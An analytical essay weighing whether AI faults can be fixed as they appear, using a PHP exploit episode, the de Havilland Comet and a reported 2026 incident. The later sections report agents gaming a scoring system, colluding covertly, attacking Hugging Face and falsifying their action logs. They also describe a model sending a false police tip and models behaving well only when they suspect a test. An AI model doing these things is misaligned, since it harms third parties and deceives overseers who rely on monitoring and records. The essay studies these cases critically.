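OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes the response. The security firm Calif found one of the flaws with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and another firm, Wiz, independently found both. For two months a coalition of maintainers, researchers and security companies worked on fixes and protections before the flaws became public. The maintainers released emergency patches on October 21. Scribner reports that governments and companies briefly took dozens of websites offline to install them. OpenAI said that, as far as it knew, AI found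 the flaws before attackers did.

Up to this point events went roughly as Ng had predicted. The flaws had gone undetected for more than a decade, even though anyone could read PHP's code, and AI then helped the defenders find them and prepare a fix. But the defenders gained time by sharing what they knew only with one another, not through open competition.

Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dated the first attempts to exploit PHP2Shell to October 17, four days before the fix, and noted that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. A patch protects a server only after someone installs it, and publishing it also shows attackers where the vulnerability was. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counted 209,276 attempts on the company's own sensors between October 21 and October 28. Only two succeeded, both by one attacker against deliberately vulnerable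 machines.

The most serious known campaign was much more selective. According to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026), the security company Dream found 24 firewalls that an attacker, probably Chinese, had broken into by combining PHP2Shell with a flaw in Linux. Most of the attacks were on October 23 and 24, two or three days after the patches. The attacker had narrowed about 19,000 firewalls down to 240 targets. On 22 of the 24, the attacker only planted a way back in. The other two belonged to a network affiliated with the US government, where Dream thinks the intruder probably still has access. Dream also found traces of AI tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi.

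A suspected North Korean group probed 216 unpatched or partly protected machines in about a dozen countries, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026).

Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* that the mass attacks many people feared had not appeared by October 27. Jones (2026) reported in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* that the security community drew criticism for its warnings. On December 3, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a real emergency or an overreaction.

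The low number of known break-ins supports Ng's case, and quick patching surely helped. But the flaws were also hard to exploit, and dozens of experts told Greig's publication that most attacks would have to be tailored to the target. An easier flaw might have made October much worse. The known total may also be too low, since an intruder can install a backdoor and leave without doing visible damage until later.

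Ng's exception held up well. The defenders with a head start included some of the best-equipped companies in the world. Alspach noted that the speed of an organization's response might depend heavily on its size. The problem also continued after the October patches. On November 23, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described another flaw that could open the same route to attackers.

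### Baptists and bootleggers

If defense needs this much coordination, governments might want to require some of it. Andreessen's main argument against new rules is that the wrong people will write them. He took the "Baptists and bootleggers" idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, and added in his June 2023 essay that the bootleggers usually win because they are cynical and the Baptists are naive. His example was banking reform after the 2008 crash, which was meant to ensure that no bank was too big to fail. He says the large banks captured the reform and grew larger.

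Ng also questioned the motives of people outside the large companies. He told the senators that nonprofits have a financial incentive to "create phantoms" and raise money to fight them, and that individuals who talk up the danger gain fame and speaking fees.

Industries do capture regulators, so the warning deserves serious attention. But the same suspicion applies to Andreessen and Ng, who both invest in AI startups that could gain from fewer rules. Who profits from a rule also doesn't determine whether the rule is good. Heavy drinking was bad for people even though bootleggers profited from Prohibition. Amodei's call in September 2026 to pace the most advanced AI might protect Anthropic's position, but it would also restrain Anthropic, and critics need to address his reasons whether or not the company benefits.

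David Sacks, a venture investor who became President Trump's adviser on AI, made the bootlegger accusation in October 2025, writing on X that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Andreessen's side has itself spent heavily on politics. In August 2025 a16z and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that began with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation and oppose those who don't. Its first declared target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a bill requiring safety plans from the largest AI developers. Brockman's funding of the network does not fit easily with Andreessen's account, in which the head of a leading AI company should want rules that keep out competitors.

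### Ng's electric motor

Ng's case against regulating the technology is more careful, because it does not depend on anybody's motives. He told the senators that Nikola Tesla's electric motor was a technology, while a blender or an electric car that uses one is an application. A regulator can list and limit the risks of an application, he argued, but a rule for motors in general makes little sense because their uses are too varied. Weeks earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order that singled out AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. Ng compared this to regulating motors by horsepower. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could drive equipment in a bioweapons lab.

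He would instead set stricter requirements for risky uses and for products with many users. A chatbot with 100 million users worries him much more than a research project with 100. This would also spare startups. A threshold based on computation spares most startups too, since few can afford to train the largest models.

Ng is right that size is a crude measure, and better methods keep letting smaller models do what only large ones could do before. Regulating how AI is used is sensible for problems such as bias in lending or errors in medicine. But unlike a bigger motor, which only turns harder, a more capable AI model can do new kinds of things, such as finding flaws that people had missed for a decade.

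A more serious problem is that his definition of technology would delay regulation until a product reaches users. In his account, a system in a company's data center, "subject to testing and experimentation", is not yet an application, because no customer can use it. That timing suits misuse, which requires a user, but a developer can lose control of an AI without having any customers. The agents that broke into another company's systems in July 2026 were still being tested. Governments already regulate some work before there is a product to sell, such as laboratory research on dangerous germs. Similar rules for AI could cover how developers contain systems during tests, without limiting horsepower.

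## The claim that faults can be fixed as they appear

Many machines that people now trust were dangerous when they were new. Engineers made them safer by finding out why they failed and changing the design. People who hold the engineering view expect the same of AI, so they see a bad incident during a test as unwelcome but useful, because developers learn what to fix.

In a 2023 episode of the podcast Eye on AI, Ng compared AI safety to the rigor of the aviation industry. According to the host's summary, he argued that "with time and global cooperation" people can build the safety measures that prevent disaster.

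Ng thought the fixes were already working. A week after the Senate forum, he wrote in *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* (Ng, 2023) that a year earlier an innocent user might have run into toxic output or dangerous instructions, but "today this is much less likely". He gave much of the credit to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that would earn high ratings.

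In a small test, Ng also gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a command it could use to supposedly start a nuclear war, then told it to reduce carbon emissions and that humans were their biggest cause. In many attempts, GPT-4 never used the command and chose options such as a publicity campaign instead. In *OpenAI Does Deep Research, Google Goes to War* (Ng, 2025), he wanted people to talk less about "AI safety" and more about responsible use, which he thought would do more to address "actual problems".

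### The Comet

Aviation's safety record is as good as Ng suggests, but the de Havilland Comet shows that fixing faults as they appear depends on many conditions. The Comet was the first jet airliner, and the British airline BOAC began carrying passengers on it in May 1952. On January 10, 1954, one broke up in the air after leaving Rome and fell into the sea near Elba, killing all 35 people on board.

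BOAC stopped flying its Comets. Investigators had little wreckage to examine and thought an engine fire was the most likely cause, so de Havilland made dozens of changes, many of them to guard against fire. The planes returned to service on March 23. None of the changes had fixed the real fault, and sixteen days later another Comet crashed near Naples, killing 21 people.

This time the government withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness. Engineers at Farnborough, the British government's aircraft research center, put a Comet's cabin in a water tank and pumped water in and out of the cabin to simulate the pressure changes of repeated flights. They used water because it barely compresses, so a failing cabin would tear instead of exploding. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, including those the plane had actually made, the cabin split at the corner of an opening in its side.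 The cause was metal fatigue, the growth of small cracks under repeated stress. Meanwhile, the navy had raised much of the Elba wreck, which showed the same kind of damage.

De Havilland had tested the Comet for fatigue before it entered service, and the test section had lasted more than 16,000 cycles. But the company had already put that section under unusually high pressure, which happened to make its metal more resistant to fatigue than that of the planes it sold. The redesigned Comet 4 began carrying passengers in October 1958, more than four years after the second crash.

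Learning from failure in this way requires several things:

- People notice the failure.
- They survive it in large enough numbers to learn from it.
- They can find the cause.
- Their fix removes the fault instead of hiding it.
- They have time to make the fix before a more dangerous design arrives.

The Comet eventually met all of these conditions, although 21 people died because the first fix was for the wrong fault. It also needed officials who could certify the design before it carried passengers and ground the aircraft when it failed. Andreessen wants much less government involvement in AI than that. Ng could reply that an airliner is an application, and that he supports regulating applications.

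### No second try

Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, agrees that trial and error works in most fields. He thinks people will probably survive if it also works for advanced AI, so safety researchers should concentrate on the cases where it fails.

Wentworth describes several ways that fixing faults as they appear could fail. An AI's abilities might jump so suddenly that developers have to get the first powerful system right. A model might behave well to deceive its testers, or the testers might not know what to look for. He imagines an AI that designs a cheap fusion generator for people's garages. The generator works perfectly, and nobody asks whether it could easily become a bomb until the plans are all over the internet. He also cites leaded gasoline, whose harm no short laboratory test would have revealed.

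Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the starkest version of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers can correct an AI while it is too weak to overpower them, but the first one strong enough to overpower them must already be safe, because otherwise nobody will be left to fix it. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but mostly cannot reach after launch. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both men work, had taken a similar position at the same Senate forum as Ng. "We can't just use the same playbook we've used for the last fifty years," he wrote in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023).

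A commenter on the forum post *Scary Mark Zuckerberg interview on AI risks where the Facebook founder says* applied the same idea to airplanes, asking readers to imagine knowing in 1850 that a single plane crash would destroy mankind. Another reader answered that making planes safer is itself a way of working on planes.

That answer is partly right. Even if developers get only one try at the first AI that could defeat them, they can learn from weaker systems beforehand. How much they can learn depends on whether weaker systems fail in the same ways as stronger ones. A model may behave well only because it has no chance of escaping, in which case its behavior is a poor guide to what a stronger model will do.

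*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a reply to Wentworth, tries to put numbers on this. It considers an extremely careful developer who starts with an AI that mostly accepts correction and improves it step by step. The essay gives a 25% chance that a sudden jump in ability ruins the project, 50% that deception or hidden problems do, and 70% that confusion about the goal does. If the three are independent, the chance of success is

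0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11%.

The figures are guesses, like Ng's, and the essay presents them as thinking out loud. But they come from the more hopeful side of that exchange. The essay argues only that trial and error could work, and it calls trying to build a superintelligence that way reckless.

### The July break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working on ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and bring back a secret code as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible, which the tests' designers had not intended. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some found a way to leave messages for one another in an internal service.

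OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents assigned work to one another, and some risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group.

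The agents found a way to get the secret codes early on. They wrongly believed that OpenAI's scoring system would check the record of their actions and reject a code obtained by cheating, so they set out to deceive it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined.

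This is strong evidence that a program can have aims that people didn't design into it. It is weaker evidence for stories where AI wants to conquer the world, since the agents' aim was to pass a test.

### Noticing the failure

People can easily miss what an agent does on a computer network, whereas a plane crash is obvious. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI has said that agents were using unsanctioned message boards in training from May, two months before the attack. The main attack began on July 11, and Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13. *Halloween 2026* (2026), an issue of The Batch, the newsletter of Ng's education company, reports OpenAI's statement that monitors of the models' reasoning, which OpenAI had not turned on for these tests, would have flagged the breach more than a day in advance.

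Developers can fix faults as they appear only if their monitoring detects them. In a smaller incident, which Anthropic disclosed in October, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site. Anthropic had assigned the model to perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to The Batch, the company has cut all its internal tests off from the live internet until it can rely on its monitoring.

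Ordinary testing also misses faults. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Narayanan and Kapoor, whose work Ng cites, describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked better in testing than it was because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor add that developers failed to catch even chatbot problems that seem extremely obvious in hindsight.

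Ng knows that companies can miss their own faults. He told the senators that even YouTube's employees had been broadly unaware that a system tuned to hold viewers' attention was spreading hateful content. He wanted outsiders to have access to the largest platforms' data, to improve "the odds of spotting problems quickly". Such access would not have covered the July agents, which had no users.

AI agents, unlike aircraft, can also tamper with the records that engineers use to find faults. At least 20% of the agents whose records the METR team examined were interested in doing so. About 7% succeeded in places, so the record showed one command when the agent had run another. The cases the team found were small trials aimed at the automated scorer, not at people, but the team could not rule out having missed more skillful ones.

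### Surviving it and finding the cause

So far the failures have been easy to survive. *Some of All Fears*, by the sportswriter and technology commentator Sharp (2026), calls the damage from the Hugging Face attack "exceptionally limited" and the reaction to it absurd. Sharp adds that banks keep offline backups, that launching nuclear weapons takes several people, and that making a biological weapon is very hard. These are good reasons to expect people to survive the next incident, but weaker reasons for confidence about much more capable systems, because the July agents were not trying to cause lasting damage and, as far as anyone knows, could not have caused a catastrophe.

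The search for a cause went reasonably well. According to The Batch, OpenAI blamed training that had rewarded cheating, tasks that the agents could not finish, and the agents' tendency to adopt goals from one another. Developers can work on all three of these causes.

But outsiders have not confirmed that explanation. The seven questions that OpenAI and the investigators agreed on did not include how the behavior arose in training. The team spent six days at OpenAI, could not run the unreleased model that was most involved, and relied on AI agents that it called "often-unreliable" to read most of the material. The team also praised OpenAI for sharing more than a thousand uncensored records and said the arrangement set an excellent precedent.

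A reader commenting on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* was less impressed, and wanted neutral investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR itself wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers conduct or review the investigation of the worst ones. Anyone who takes the comparison with aviation seriously should support these proposals.

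### OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI responded much as an airline would. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, announced that the company had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI also isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and extended its monitoring to all of its strongest models' training and testing that involved tools. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

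The new system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to stop the work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) pointed out a weakness in that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company knew this and had designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

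The August repairs were not enough. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In the same period, the company delayed its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorized behavior.

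OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the safeguards that followed. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

As with the Comet's return to service, OpenAI's first repairs left a way for the trouble to recur. OpenAI's second failure was far milder, though, and it led to better protection. The bigger difference is the time available. De Havilland took more than four years to bring back a redesigned airliner, while OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in all. Software can be repaired faster, but new models also arrive much faster than new airliners.

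### Fixes that hide the fault

Wentworth mainly worries about repairs that only seem to work. He imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. They soon learn to write programs that fail silently, which makes the dashboard look better without helping customers.

He thinks RLHF has the same flaw. If people reward answers that look good to them, training can remove some faults, but it also favors any fault that people tend to overlook. This is his sharpest disagreement with Ng, who treats RLHF as a large part of the fix.

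The same thing could happen with a model's written reasoning. Suppose a developer tries to stop a model from taking shortcuts by penalizing it whenever its reasoning mentions one. The model may take fewer shortcuts, or it may take just as many and stop mentioning them. A developer who looked only at the written reasoning could not tell which had happened. OpenAI says one kind of monitor would have caught the July break-in early, and the penalty might also make that kind of monitor ineffective. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their written reasoning.

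Ng's example of toxic answers is fair evidence that some repairs work, because ordinary users would have noticed if the problem had continued. Developers have a harder time confirming a repair when the model may be able to detect the test.

A model can break the rules less often in tests even if the developer hasn't fixed the fault, because it may behave well only when it suspects a test. Suppose one model breaks the rules in 30% of test scenarios and its successor does so in only 3%. If the successor suspects a test in 90% of the scenarios and always behaves well in them, but breaks the rules in 30% of the rest, its overall rate is 0.1 × 30% = 3%, even though it hasn't improved at all when it thinks the situation is real.

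Those numbers are invented, and one of Anthropic's results suggests that the truth is better. Claude Opus 5.5 voiced such suspicions less often but broke out in only 3.3% of scenarios, so suspicion probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. It would be more direct to compare how often each model breaks the rules when it voices suspicion and when it doesn't, though a model can also suspect a test without saying so.

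### Repair or pause

People drew opposite conclusions from these events. An unsigned article in The Batch's October 2026 Halloween issue acknowledged that the July agents had recognized the break-in as unethical and gone ahead anyway. It still argued for better software engineering and safety practices "rather than a pause in AI development". It called for developers to train agents to stop when they cannot finish a task within the rules, to isolate tests properly and to use the monitors they already have.

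This is sensible advice, and most people worried about AI would agree with it. The contrast between repairing faults and pausing is harder to defend. Grounding the Comet was part of repairing it, and OpenAI stopped training twice while it made repairs. The Batch may have been referring to a long, industry-wide halt, which would cost much more than a two-week halt at one company.

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for slowing down. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over "the entire internet" through a lasting network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To use the Comet comparison, he doubted that developers would have enough time to fix one failure before a much worse one happened.

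He was not alone. In August, 1,376 people who work on advanced AI had signed a letter warning that the world may need "the option to buy time" (Deseret News, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also called for a slowdown. But when OpenAI described its first pause that August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Amodei has good reason to want companies and countries to act together, because a company that stops alone gives its competitors time to catch up.

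Sharp is unpersuaded, noting that Amodei was among the OpenAI researchers who in 2019 thought the language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and that Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. Sharp calls the industry's fears vague and unfalsifiable. That is unfair to Amodei's prediction about a swarm, which has a deadline between March and September 2027. Because he was predicting what a swarm could do, he would not be proved wrong if none appeared on the internet in 2027, but researchers could test in a closed network whether agents can spread and survive in that way.
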